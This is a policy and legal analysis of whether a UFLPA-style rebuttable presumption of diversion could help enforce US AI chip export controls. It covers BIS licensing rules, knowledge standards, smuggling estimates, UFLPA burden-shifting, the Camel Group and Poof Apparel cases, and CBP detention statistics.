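# Burden-Shifting Presumptions and Origin Tracing as Models for Enforcing AI Chip Export Controls

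## AI chip export controls and the difficulty of proving diversion

Export controls require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 7, 2022, the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run large AI models, chiefly to keep those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain these controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip controls a year after they began.

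Chips still reach China despite export controls. Often, a buyer in a third country places what looks like a lawful order and then ships the chips onward. This is diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a place, user or use that its authorization does not cover. To punish someone for diversion, BIS has to prove that it happened and, in many cases, that the person knew.

US import law reverses the burden of proof for forced labor. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), in force since June 2022, customs officers treat goods from Xinjiang, a region of western China, as made with forced labor unless the importer proves otherwise. This is a rebuttable presumption, in which proof of one fact (the "basic fact", here origin in Xinjiang) leads the law to treat a second fact as true until the other side proves the contrary. A similar presumption for AI chips would treat chips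 in some defined situation as diverted unless the seller or owner proved otherwise, with technical tracing as part of the proof. Whether this would work depends on whether an honest seller could meet that burden and how much the rule would hinder lawful trade.

### From the designer to the user

Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the AI chip market, designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers. A packager then mounts the bare piece of silicon, the die, next to stacks of fast memory and tests the result. TSMC does some of this packaging and testing itself, and outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) do the rest. The finished chip goes to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which typically puts eight of them in one machine and sells the machine to a data center operator, directly or through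 a distributor. The operator may use the machine itself or rent out its computing time, and the renter can be on another continent.

Much of this happens outside the United States, but the EAR still apply because they follow the item. Under the foreign direct product rule, for example, a chip made in Taiwan falls under US jurisdiction if the factory used certain American technology or software to make it, or equipment derived from such technology, as all advanced foundries do. A company in Singapore therefore needs an American license to send such a chip to China, even if neither the company nor the chip has ever been in the United States. The EAR call such a shipment a reexport. They also cover a "transfer (in-country)", a change of user or use within one foreign country.

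BIS overhauled the license requirement in November 2026. The new rule took effect on November 19 and kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule covers chips above the performance limits of export category 3A090 and servers that contain them (4A090). A seller now needs a license on any of three grounds.

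Whether an advanced chip needs an export license depends first on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups and requires a license for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if the exporter reports the sale.

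Whether a sale needs a license can also depend on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this applies even when the buyer is located elsewhere, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe.

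The third ground, added in November, is how the chips will be used. An exporter needs a license to ship chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing speed, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

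BIS can approve chip exports that require a license, and in January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A server maker needs no license to sell to an ordinary company in Germany or Japan that has no Chinese parent and no significant Chinese customers. Until November 19, the same was true of sales to such companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

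### Origin and end use

The UFLPA restricts goods based on where they came from, while export controls depend on where goods end up and what happens to them there. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses the exported or reexported items", and excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries. The glossary does not define end use, which ordinarily means what an item is finally used for. Under the plain words of the end-user definition, someone who rents a chip remotely uses it without receiving it. That may be why BIS framed the November rule on data centers as a control on use.

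The origin of a good, such as where a bale of cotton grew, is a past fact that later events cannot change. The evidence may be forged or hard to find, but an importer who settles the question once does not have to settle it again.

End use occurs after export, so at the time of sale a seller can offer only evidence of the buyer's intentions and means. A server can stay in service for years, and its owner can resell it, move it or take on a new customer at any time. Proof that it was in a Johor data center in March does not prove that it was still there in April. The November rule accounts for such changes. According to Morrison Foerster, its data center control also covers a later change from a permitted use to a prohibited one, whether or not the current holder was party to the original export.

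This makes the UFLPA awkward to copy for chips. An importer has to prove something about the history of goods it is bringing in, whereas a chip exporter would have to prove periodically that goods it no longer holds have not been diverted. End use does have one practical advantage over origin, because it can be checked directly. An inspector can visit a data center and a working chip can respond to a signal, but nobody can go back to observe a past harvest.

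### What the government must prove

Violations of the EAR can lead to civil penalties, which BIS pursues itself, or to criminal prosecution. BIS opens a civil case with a charging letter that sets out the essential facts and states that there is "reason to believe" a violation occurred. If the company contests the charge, BIS must prove to an administrative law judge that the violation more likely than not occurred. The penalties include fines and an order that cuts the company off from US exports, which could be worse than the fine for a server maker.

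Civil liability for an unlicensed export is generally strict, so the exporter is liable whatever it knew. Section 764.2(a) of BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement chapter of the EAR, forbids any transaction contrary to the regulations and mentions no state of mind. But section 764.2(e) forbids people to buy, sell, store, transport, finance or service an item "with knowledge that a violation" has occurred or is about to occur. BIS (2011) makes the same distinction in its penalty guidance, noting that knowledge or intent is an element of some violations. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* notes that section 764.2(e) corresponds to General Prohibition Ten, one of the ten basic prohibitions in the EAR.

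In the glossary, BIS defines "knowledge" to include both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer that awareness from "the conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or from the "willful avoidance of facts". A seller who deliberately avoids asking where its servers are going can therefore have "knowledge" of their destination. The definition does not quantify "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made knowledge easier to prove. The version in force in August 2026 still used "high probability".

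The difficulty of proving a violation depends on who sold what to whom. If an American server maker ships a rack of AI servers straight to Shenzhen without a license, BIS has to show that the rack contained controlled chips, that the company exported it and that no license existed. Shipping records would prove most of that, and the company's state of mind is irrelevant to its civil liability.

Suppose instead that the buyer is a firm in Japan whose ultimate parent turns out to be headquartered in Beijing. The May 2026 guidance bases the license requirement on the location of the parent's headquarters and does not mention what the exporter knew. On that reading, liability is still strict, and the hard part for BIS is tracing ownership through any holding companies in between.

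In a third case, the Japanese buyer has no Chinese parent, the sale needs no license, and six months later the rack is running in Shenzhen. Whoever shipped it from Japan to China broke the law and is strictly liable, but may be a shell company with no assets, outside the practical reach of American courts. To hold the server maker responsible under General Prohibition Ten, BIS has to prove that the rack was diverted, which means finding machines in a country where American inspectors cannot move freely. It also has to prove that the server maker dealt with the rack knowing, in the broad sense, that a violation was coming. The company must have this knowledge when it acts, before someone else diverts the rack. (A separate paragraph of the regulations, on causing or aiding a violation, names no state of mind, but BIS would still have to connect something the server maker did to the later shipment.)

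The new data center rule requires much the same proof. BIS must show that the operator supplies computing above the threshold to Chinese-owned companies, and that the exporter had knowledge of this "at the time of the transaction", in Morrison Foerster's words.

Criminal cases are even harder to prove because the prosecution must show beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant acted "willfully", which in practice means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

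In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found that this announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but it also contains statements about the legal status of earlier data center deals that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". A defendant can therefore dispute which rule applied to shipments made in that period, before the question of knowledge arises.

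A presumption of diversion would relieve the government of proving that the rack went to China, but it would not by itself show that the seller knew.

### How many chips go missing

There are only estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China. The most detailed is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.) The median is about a third of China's total AI compute. The estimate excludes machines outside China that Chinese customers rent.

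Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with a list of publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, the indictment of Supermicro employees and press reports about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the total. Epoch AI lowers the total because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raises the result to account for undetected cases.

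Scaling detected smuggling up to a total depends on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the top as 60%). If 150,000 detected chips reached China, a detection rate of 25% implies a total of 600,000, a rate of 10% implies 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% implies fewer than 190,000. The 25% is drawn by analogy, mainly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier transactions. The comparison seems fair for smuggling through front companies, but the figure is not a measurement of chip smuggling. With this method, Epoch AI estimates a median of about 530,000 chips.

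The resale estimate starts from China's gray market and multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024. It assumes each vendor sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips per year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and never appear on the market. The median estimate is about 700,000.

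The published figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on diversion. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging the two sets of simulated results also narrows the interval. The interval is probably too narrow, because both estimates rely on the same reporting and several cases appear in both.

Two earlier estimates were lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled small purchases by shell companies through resellers, and large purchases by real cloud companies that act as fronts and buy directly from server makers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, extended the CNAS estimate through 2025. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison,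 with 90% intervals for computing capacity.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The chip counts are fairly close. The gap in computing capacity is wider because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models, with Nvidia's Blackwell generation making up about half of the 2025 total. The agreement between the counts is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model and several of its inputs from CNAS.

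Even an exact total of diverted chips would not help BIS in a particular case, because it would not identify any diverted chip or its seller. The total does matter for designing a presumption. Epoch AI's median estimate is that diverted chips make up roughly 3% of the world's AI compute. The share among chips outside the United States must be higher, but a rule that presumed diversion for every exported chip would still be wrong far more often than right. The basic fact that triggers the presumption would have to identify a situation in which diversion is much more common.

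## How the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act shifts the burden of proof

Courts have long presumed that a correctly addressed and stamped letter reached its addressee. Once the sender proves the mailing (the basic fact), the court treats delivery (the presumed fact) as true unless the addressee brings evidence that the letter never came. Under the UFLPA, the basic fact is origin in Xinjiang and the presumed fact is forced labor, but an importer has to do much more than the addressee to rebut the presumption.

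The burden of proof has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision maker, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence leaves the matter in doubt. In federal civil trials, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence normally lets a presumption shift only the burden of production. For example, if a mailed letter is presumed to have been delivered, the addressee must offer some evidence that it never came, but a sender who had to prove delivery at the outset still has to convince the court of it. Congress can write a stronger presumption into a statute, and in the UFLPA it shifted both burdens to the importer. If US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which enforces the Act at the ports, knows that goods came from Xinjiang but cannot tell whether they were made with forced labor, the importer loses.

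The standard of proof sets how sure the decision maker must be. The table ranks the standards used in forced-labor and export control cases from weakest to strongest. A withhold release order directs ports to hold a producer's goods, and a Finding is a firmer determination that allows CBP to seize them.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | CBP | A withhold release order |
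| Reasonable cause to believe | The task force that keeps the UFLPA Entity List | Adding a company to the list |
| Probable cause | CBP | A Finding |
| More likely than not | BIS | A contested civil export case |
| Clear and convincing evidence | An importer, or a listed company | A UFLPA exception, or removal from the list |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Federal prosecutors | A criminal conviction |

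In *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2026), Judge Lisa Wang of the US Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, quoted an appeals court's explanation that clear and convincing evidence must persuade the decision maker that a claim is "highly probable". The weaker standards are harder to tell apart. In an earlier case about the listing of the Chinese printer maker Ninestar, the same court chose "reasonable cause" as the standard for listing decisions partly to match the one for withhold release orders, so the standards in the top two rows are nearly the same.

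### Presumptions, bans and blacklists

The UFLPA combines a presumption with strict liability, so the government does not have to prove what happened or that the importer knew about it. Strict liability also applies in civil export cases. The law firm Debevoise's *Trump Administration Issues 2025 UFLPA Strategy and Related Updates* (2025) notes that the Act has no intent requirement and no exemption for small amounts. An importer who did not know that a component came from Xinjiang can still lose the shipment.

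Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 already banned imports made with forced labor anywhere. The UFLPA changes how CBP decides which goods that ban covers. Unlike an outright ban on Xinjiang goods, it lets importers try to prove that their goods were made without forced labor. The practical difference may be small. The law firm Allen & Overy (2022) predicted that the presumption "may effectively amount to a complete import ban" because of the restrictions on independent auditing in Xinjiang.

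The BIS Entity List and the UFLPA Entity List are both blacklists. A seller needs a license to export to a company on the BIS list, and BIS does not have to infer anything about the particular shipment. When a company is on the UFLPA list, however, CBP presumes that forced labor went into everything the company makes.

A "presumption of denial" is a policy under which BIS reviews license applications with denial as the default. Despite its name, it does not treat any fact about the applicant as true, and the applicant cannot compel a license by proving some fact false. The January 2026 move to case-by-case review therefore changed how BIS would use its discretion but did not change who must prove a violation.

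### The two basic facts

Congress enacted the UFLPA (*Public Law 117-78*) in December 2021. Section 3(a) directs the Commissioner of CBP to presume that section 307 bars a product if any part of it was mined or made in Xinjiang, or if a company on the UFLPA Entity List made it, wherever that company's factory is. Either basic fact triggers the presumption, so it covers both a shirt sewn in Vietnam from thread that contains some Xinjiang cotton and a battery that a listed company makes in eastern China from materials with no connection to Xinjiang.

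Under section 3(b), CBP can grant an exception only if the importer meets three conditions:

- it has fully complied with the government's guidance on due diligence, supply chain tracing and evidence;
- it has "completely and substantively" answered every inquiry from CBP about the goods;
- clear and convincing evidence shows that no forced labor went into them, wholly or in part.

An importer with strong evidence about labor conditions can therefore still fail because it left one of CBP's questions unanswered.

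The whole burden falls on the importer of record, usually a U.S. company that did not run the factory. Its suppliers and their suppliers hold the evidence. Some of them are in China, and none has a duty under American law to hand it over. A chip seller under a presumption of diversion would likewise depend on its buyers for evidence.

### Detention and review

In June 2026 CBP replaced its 2022 guidance on the Act with a manual covering all its forced-labor powers. *CBP Releases New Forced Labor Enforcement Guidance for Importers* (2026), a summary by the freight company Green Worldwide, describes two routes for UFLPA cases, which differ in how much CBP knows.

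CBP uses the "potential input" route when it has information suggesting that goods may come from Xinjiang or a listed company. It may detain the shipment and send the importer a notice. The importer then has 30 days to reply through an online portal. CBP can grant up to two extensions totaling 90 days if the importer asks before the 30 days run out. CBP may also demand a bond for three times the value of the detained goods.

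When CBP has information that goods come from Xinjiang or a listed company, it uses the "direct input" route and excludes them without detaining them first. The importer then has 180 days to export the goods, destroy them or file a protest with evidence.

An importer whose goods CBP has detained can ask for either of two reviews. In an applicability review, handled by one of CBP's industry centers, the importer argues that the Act does not cover the goods because nothing in them came from Xinjiang or a listed company. In an exception review, handled by CBP's Forced Labor Division, the importer accepts that the Act covers the goods and tries to show that no forced labor was used. Section 3(b) requires clear and convincing evidence for an exception but sets no standard for showing that the Act does not apply.

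CBP itself has confused showing that the Act does not cover a shipment with showing that the shipment was made without forced labor. In 2023 it detained a shipment from Camel Energy, a subsidiary of the Chinese battery maker Camel Group, and the company sent documents on whether the Act applied. According to Judge Wang's opinion, a CBP email of September 13, 2023 told the company that it had shown the shipment "was not manufactured with forced labor". The company had shown only that the Act did not cover its goods, and CBP later put a note on file explaining that its review had not considered forced labor.

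The potential-input route also changes who has to prove the basic fact. In the letter example, the sender must prove the mailing before the court presumes anything. *New Compliance Tools*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026), describes a potential input as one where CBP "suspects but has not confirmed" a connection. The importer then has to disprove the basic fact by showing that the connection does not exist, and must disprove the presumed fact only if that fails. A chip rule could be written either way, but it would burden sellers far less if BIS had to prove the basic fact first than if BIS's suspicion were enough.

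When importers win, they appear to do so by showing that the Act doesn't apply to their goods, rather than by rebutting the presumption. International Trade Today's *No Importers Have Overcome UFLPA Rebuttable Presumption So Far, CBP Official Says* (2022) quoted Elva Muneton, who then led CBP's UFLPA task force, about a month after the presumption took effect. She had seen no documentation that overcame it, though she said many importers were probably still assembling their papers. There seems to be no public record of an exception since. This is some evidence that CBP has granted none, because section 3(c) requires it to publish a report within 30 days of granting an exception, identifying the goods and the evidence. In August 2026 the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *DHS Adds 43 Companies to UFLPA Entity List in Largest-Ever Single Expansion* (2026) still referred to "low approval rates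 for rebuttal submissions", which could be read to mean that CBP has approved a few, but the firm cited no example.

Several features of the law discourage importers from seeking an exception. An importer who requests one concedes the connection to Xinjiang and must meet the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. If the request succeeds, a public report describes that evidence. The importer also gains very little because, as Judge Wang noted, the Act makes no allowance for repeat shipments and offers no company-wide exception. The next shipment from the same factory must meet the same standard with its own evidence.

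CBP has begun to let some importers prove their case earlier. *Navigating the Complexities of Forced Labor Laws* (Santos, Rock et al., 2026), a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a program in which technology companies supply a digital "product passport" and the importer validates its supply chain with CBP before the goods arrive. According to the guide, the program is at an early stage and only certain ports accept it. CBP also gives priority to members of its trusted-trader program when it detains their goods.

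Even after CBP releases goods at the port, it can order the importer to return them. An importer who fails to do so can owe three times the goods' entered value.

### A circuit board with one suspect part

Suppose an American company imports 2,000 circuit boards from an assembler in Malaysia. Each board has an aluminum heat sink worth about a dollar. The heat sink maker, in southern China, buys aluminum bars from a company that has bought metal from Xinjiang, where China has large smelters. CBP does not know whether this batch contains any of that metal, so it treats the aluminum as a possible Xinjiang input and detains all 2,000 boards, regardless of the part's low value.

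The importer decides to seek an applicability review. It has to follow the metal from the mine to the finished board and show that no step took place in Xinjiang or at a listed company. According to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … the New CBP Supply Chain* (2026), CBP may require documents for metals on mining, smelting, refining, casting and finishing. For these boards, the file would probably include:

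- the assembler's bill of materials, naming the heat sink and its maker, and its production records for these 2,000 boards;
- a flowchart of every production step, with the company and location responsible for each;
- purchase orders, invoices and proof of payment for each sale, from the ore to the board;
- bills of lading and import and export records for each movement between factories;
- inventory and production records from each factory that link the batch of metal it received to the batch it shipped;
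- English translations, numbered and in searchable form.

A signed statement from the assembler that its boards contain no Xinjiang metal would not be enough. McAllister and colleagues report that CBP is unlikely to accept affidavits, redacted records, untranslated documents or incomplete information about suppliers further up the chain. In an earlier note on battery imports, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) similarly reported that CBP considers generic supplier certificates and form letters inadequate and wants records specific to the product and the transaction.

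Suppose every record arrives in time except one. A trader sold the bar maker its raw metal and refuses to name the smelter. The importer can prove who bought, shipped and processed the metal at every step after the trader, but not where it was smelted. The other documents cannot fill this gap because they all concern metal of unknown origin. A complete set of records is also harder to assemble than any single record. If six suppliers each had a 95% chance of producing their records by the deadline, and the chances were independent, the importer would have the full set only about 74% of the time.

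Foley & Lardner warn that an unexplained break in the records can undermine a submission even when the importer has documented most of the supply chain. CBP could then exclude the boards. The importer could export them, destroy them, or file a protest and keep asking the trader for the name. If a suitable laboratory test of the metal's origin exists, the importer might also submit the results, which CBP's guidance treats as support for the records.

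The importer could request an exception instead, but not knowing which smelter was involved would be a bigger problem there. The Act requires a complete answer to every inquiry, and McAllister and colleagues say that a gap for even one supplier can undermine the whole request. The importer would also need evidence of who recruited and paid the smelter's workers and whether they were free to leave.

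If the heat sink maker itself were on the UFLPA Entity List, the smelter's location would not matter, because the second basic fact would hold. The importer could then contest applicability only by arguing that the heat sinks came from another company.

An importer's good conduct does not make up for missing records either. The law firm Steptoe compared CBP's guidance with the European Commission's guidance on the EU's forced-labor ban. The Commission concentrates on whether a company has systems to find and reduce labor risks. CBP mainly wants proof about the particular goods it is reviewing, and considers a company's systems chiefly when the company seeks an exception. But a company without such systems is unlikely to have the records when it needs them. Miller & Chevalier's *Updated CBP Guidance on Forced Labor Due Diligence* describes a case study in CBP's guidance in which an importer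 finds a warning sign of Xinjiang sourcing and runs a mock detention to see whether it can gather the documents quickly enough.

Server makers that import circuit boards into the United States already carry this burden.

### How companies get on and off the list

Seven federal departments and offices, led by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), form the Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force, which keeps the UFLPA Entity List. A member agency recommends a company for the list, and the members decide by majority vote. Outsiders can send in information about possible candidates, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

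The Act allows the task force to list a company on any of four grounds:

- it uses forced labor in Xinjiang;
- it works with the Xinjiang government to recruit, move or receive forced labor, or to move members of persecuted groups out of the region;
- it exports goods made by companies listed on either of those grounds to the United States;
- it sources material from Xinjiang, or from people who work with the regional government on its labor programs.

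The UFLPA Entity List grew from 20 companies in June 2022 to 144 by August 2025, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force Release of the 2025 Update* (2025). It did not change for the next year. On August 3, 2026, the task force added 43 companies, its largest single expansion. The law firm Covington found many of them in aluminum, apparel, cotton and tomatoes, and others in mining, pharmaceuticals, electronics and energy. Another law firm, Fredrikson, counted four companies listed for moving workers and 41 for sourcing from Xinjiang, with two listed on both grounds. Listings take effect immediately, so importers with goods at sea had no time to change suppliers.

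Three genomics companies, BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech, joined the list on October 29, bringing the total to 190. Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026) reported the task force's conclusion that they help the Xinjiang government run mass surveillance with genetic data. None of the four grounds for listing mentions surveillance. Tang (2026), in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*, reported that DHS also accused the companies of "either" sourcing material from Xinjiang or working with the regional government on forced labor. BGI denied using forced labor in any form. The episode suggests that a list can serve purposes other than the presumption's. DHS emphasized surveillance, but the legal effect is that CBP presumes every gene sequencer the companies ship to the United States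 was made with forced labor.

MGI Tech told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that it would seek removal from the list (Ma, 2026, *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting; ‘forced labor’ allegations absurd*). The *Camel Group* ruling shows that removal will be hard to win.

The task force listed Camel Group in August 2023. Its evidence was a report from Sheffield Hallam University and a 2017 post on the official WeChat page of Toksun County in Xinjiang. The post named Camel Group among companies that took part in a "handover ceremony" for workers from the mainly Uyghur south of the region. Camel Group asked to be removed that November. It sent employee lists, corporate records and affidavits, denied joining any labor transfer program, and argued that the program in the post had ended in 2019. The task force refused in July 2024, citing public information from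 2017, 2023 and 2024. It said it had "reasonable cause to believe" that the company was still working with the county to recruit people who were probably Uyghurs, Kazakhs or Kyrgyz.

Camel Group sued. It argued that "reasonable cause" was too weak a standard for refusing to remove a company from the list and that the task force had to justify its decision by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The government defended "reasonable cause", but its brief was inconsistent about who had to prove what. On August 14, 2026, Judge Wang rejected both positions. She reasoned that a company seeking removal is asking to change the status quo, so it bears the burden of proof. It must show by clear and convincing evidence that it does not meet the listing criteria, or no longer does.

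She took that standard from the exception in section 3(b). An importer needs clear and convincing evidence to free one shipment of a listed company's goods. If the company could leave the list on weaker evidence, it would be easier to free all of its goods than a single shipment. The argument is reasonable, but the Act does not state a standard for removal, and a higher court could read the Act differently.

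It is now much easier to list a company than to remove one, because listing requires only reasonable cause while removal requires clear and convincing evidence. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the task force can surely list the company, and the company cannot get off the list. The listing decision is then close to final, because a court will not reweigh the evidence. As Judge Wang explained, the burden of proof before the agency is separate from the court's standard of review, and the court considers only whether the task force acted arbitrarily or broke the law.

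Judge Wang sent Camel Group's case back because the task force had not made its standard clear, and gave the task force 45 days to decide again. She kept the company on the list in the meantime.

The judge also rejected several arguments that chip companies might raise against a presumption of diversion. CBP's release of earlier shipments from Camel's subsidiary did not bind the task force, because a company that helps to move workers can still send a clean shipment. Camel Group also claimed a denial of due process, but she cited precedents under which "no one has a constitutional right to conduct foreign commerce" in products that Congress has excluded. Those cases were about trade restrictions, and they would help the government less if BIS used a presumption to impose a fine.

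Other companies have had little more success. Santos and colleagues noted in February 2026 that Ninestar was still suing and still listed, although there were signs that the task force would remove it. The published totals since August 2025 are 144, 187 and 190. These match the additions alone, so the list has had no net removals in that time.

### North Korean labor and withhold release orders

Congress used the same device four years before the UFLPA, in the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) of 2017. Section 321 of that act added a presumption about North Korean workers, which CBP's guidance calls section 321A. The provision, codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, bars "significant" goods made wholly or partly by North Korean nationals or citizens anywhere in the world, unless CBP finds clear and convincing evidence that no forced, convict or indentured labor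 was used. The workers' nationality triggers the presumption, and it is much harder to determine from shipping papers than a place of production. Since 2024, CBP has excluded such goods without detaining them first, and the importer has 180 days to protest.

A failed protest by the importer Poof Apparel shows how the clear and convincing standard works in practice. In December 2020, CBP detained two shipments of women's and girls' clothing that Poof had bought from a factory in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Poof argued that the factory employed only Chinese nationals and submitted a social audit and copies of the workers' identity cards.

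CBP (2021) denied the protest, finding the documents inconsistent. The payroll listed 49 workers, the protest gave the number as 46 in one place and about 50 in another, and there were only 45 identity cards, most of them too dark or overexposed to check. The auditors had interviewed 10 of the 49 workers. One of their photographs showed boxes of protective clothing identical to boxes in a Guardian investigation of North Korean labor in Dandong.

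Some of CBP's inferences were weak. It suggested that the auditors had left out the other 39 workers because those workers spoke Korean, although auditors commonly interview only a sample. A prosecutor could not have relied on that inference, but CBP did not have to prove that any worker was North Korean. Although Poof had disputed this basic fact, CBP asked whether Poof had shown by clear and convincing evidence that the factory used no forced labor. As in the potential-input route, the importer had to disprove the fact that was supposed to trigger the presumption.

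Ordinary enforcement of section 307 starts with evidence about particular goods. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026) explains that anyone can report a suspicion to CBP. If the information "reasonably but not conclusively indicates" forced labor, the Commissioner issues a withhold release order. The importer then has three months to contest the detention and must show that it made "every reasonable effort" to find out who made the goods and under what conditions. Judge Wang cited a regulation that requires the importer to provide "satisfactory evidence", a looser phrase than "clear and convincing".

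Even before the UFLPA, the importer carried the burden of proof once Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had issued an order. The UFLPA removed the need for CBP to collect evidence of forced labor for each producer or class of goods. CBP had already moved partway in this direction in early 2021, when it issued a withhold release order covering all cotton and tomato products from Xinjiang. The UFLPA also raised the standard of proof for the importer and cut the time to respond to a detention from three months to 30 days.

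CBP can issue a Finding and seize goods once its evidence is strong enough. Summaries of the June 2026 guidance give the threshold as probable cause, while the Congressional Research Service writes that the Commissioner must determine that the goods are "conclusively" subject to the ban. Under either standard, CBP must explain its decision. In September 2025, the Court of International Trade set aside a Finding that Kingtom Aluminio, an aluminum company in the Dominican Republic, had challenged. Santos and colleagues report that the court found CBP's notice and public record to be mostly recitations of the law, with no reasoned link between the facts and the decision.

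| Procedure | What sets it off | What CBP does | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFLPA, potential input | Suspected link to Xinjiang or a listed company | Usually detains the goods | 30 days, with extensions |
| UFLPA, direct input | Link that CBP has established | Excludes the goods | 180 days |
| CAATSA | Work by North Korean nationals | Excludes the goods | 180 days |
| Withhold release order | Reasonable suspicion about a class of goods | Detains the goods | Three months |
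| Finding | Probable cause, and approval by the Secretary of Homeland Security | May seize the goods | 30 days |

A court reviewing a UFLPA exclusion has less to examine than the court had in *Kingtom*, because Congress has already reached a conclusion about forced labor for a whole region and CBP does not need to reach its own. A bill before the House, H.R. 2310, would take a similar approach to cobalt. It would restrict goods containing cobalt refined in China, on the presumption that the cobalt was produced with child and forced labor in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The basic fact (refining) and the presumed fact (mining conditions) would therefore concern different countries.

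## What the detention figures show, and the cost of stopping lawful goods

CBP publishes running totals of its UFLPA stops on an online dashboard, which it launched in March 2023 and rebuilt in January 2026. The dashboard is the best public record of how a burden-shifting presumption works in practice. It is easy to misread because CBP has changed what it counts, and because neither a release nor a denial shows whether CBP was right to stop the goods.

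### Two ways of counting

Until January 2026, CBP counted each shipment once, however many kinds of goods it contained. CBP's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* (2026) announced a switch to counting "individual import transactions". Santos and colleagues explain that, in practice, each commodity now counts separately, so a consignment of shirts, dresses and trousers counts as three shipments. CBP also redefined "stopped" to cover any shipment that its systems flag as a possible violation and hold back from release, even if no officer examines it and the importer never hears about it.

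For fiscal 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025), Santos and colleagues report 7,423 stopped shipments under the old counting method and 22,398 under the new one. The total value of the shipments is about $191 million under both, so most of the difference probably comes from the new method splitting shipments up.

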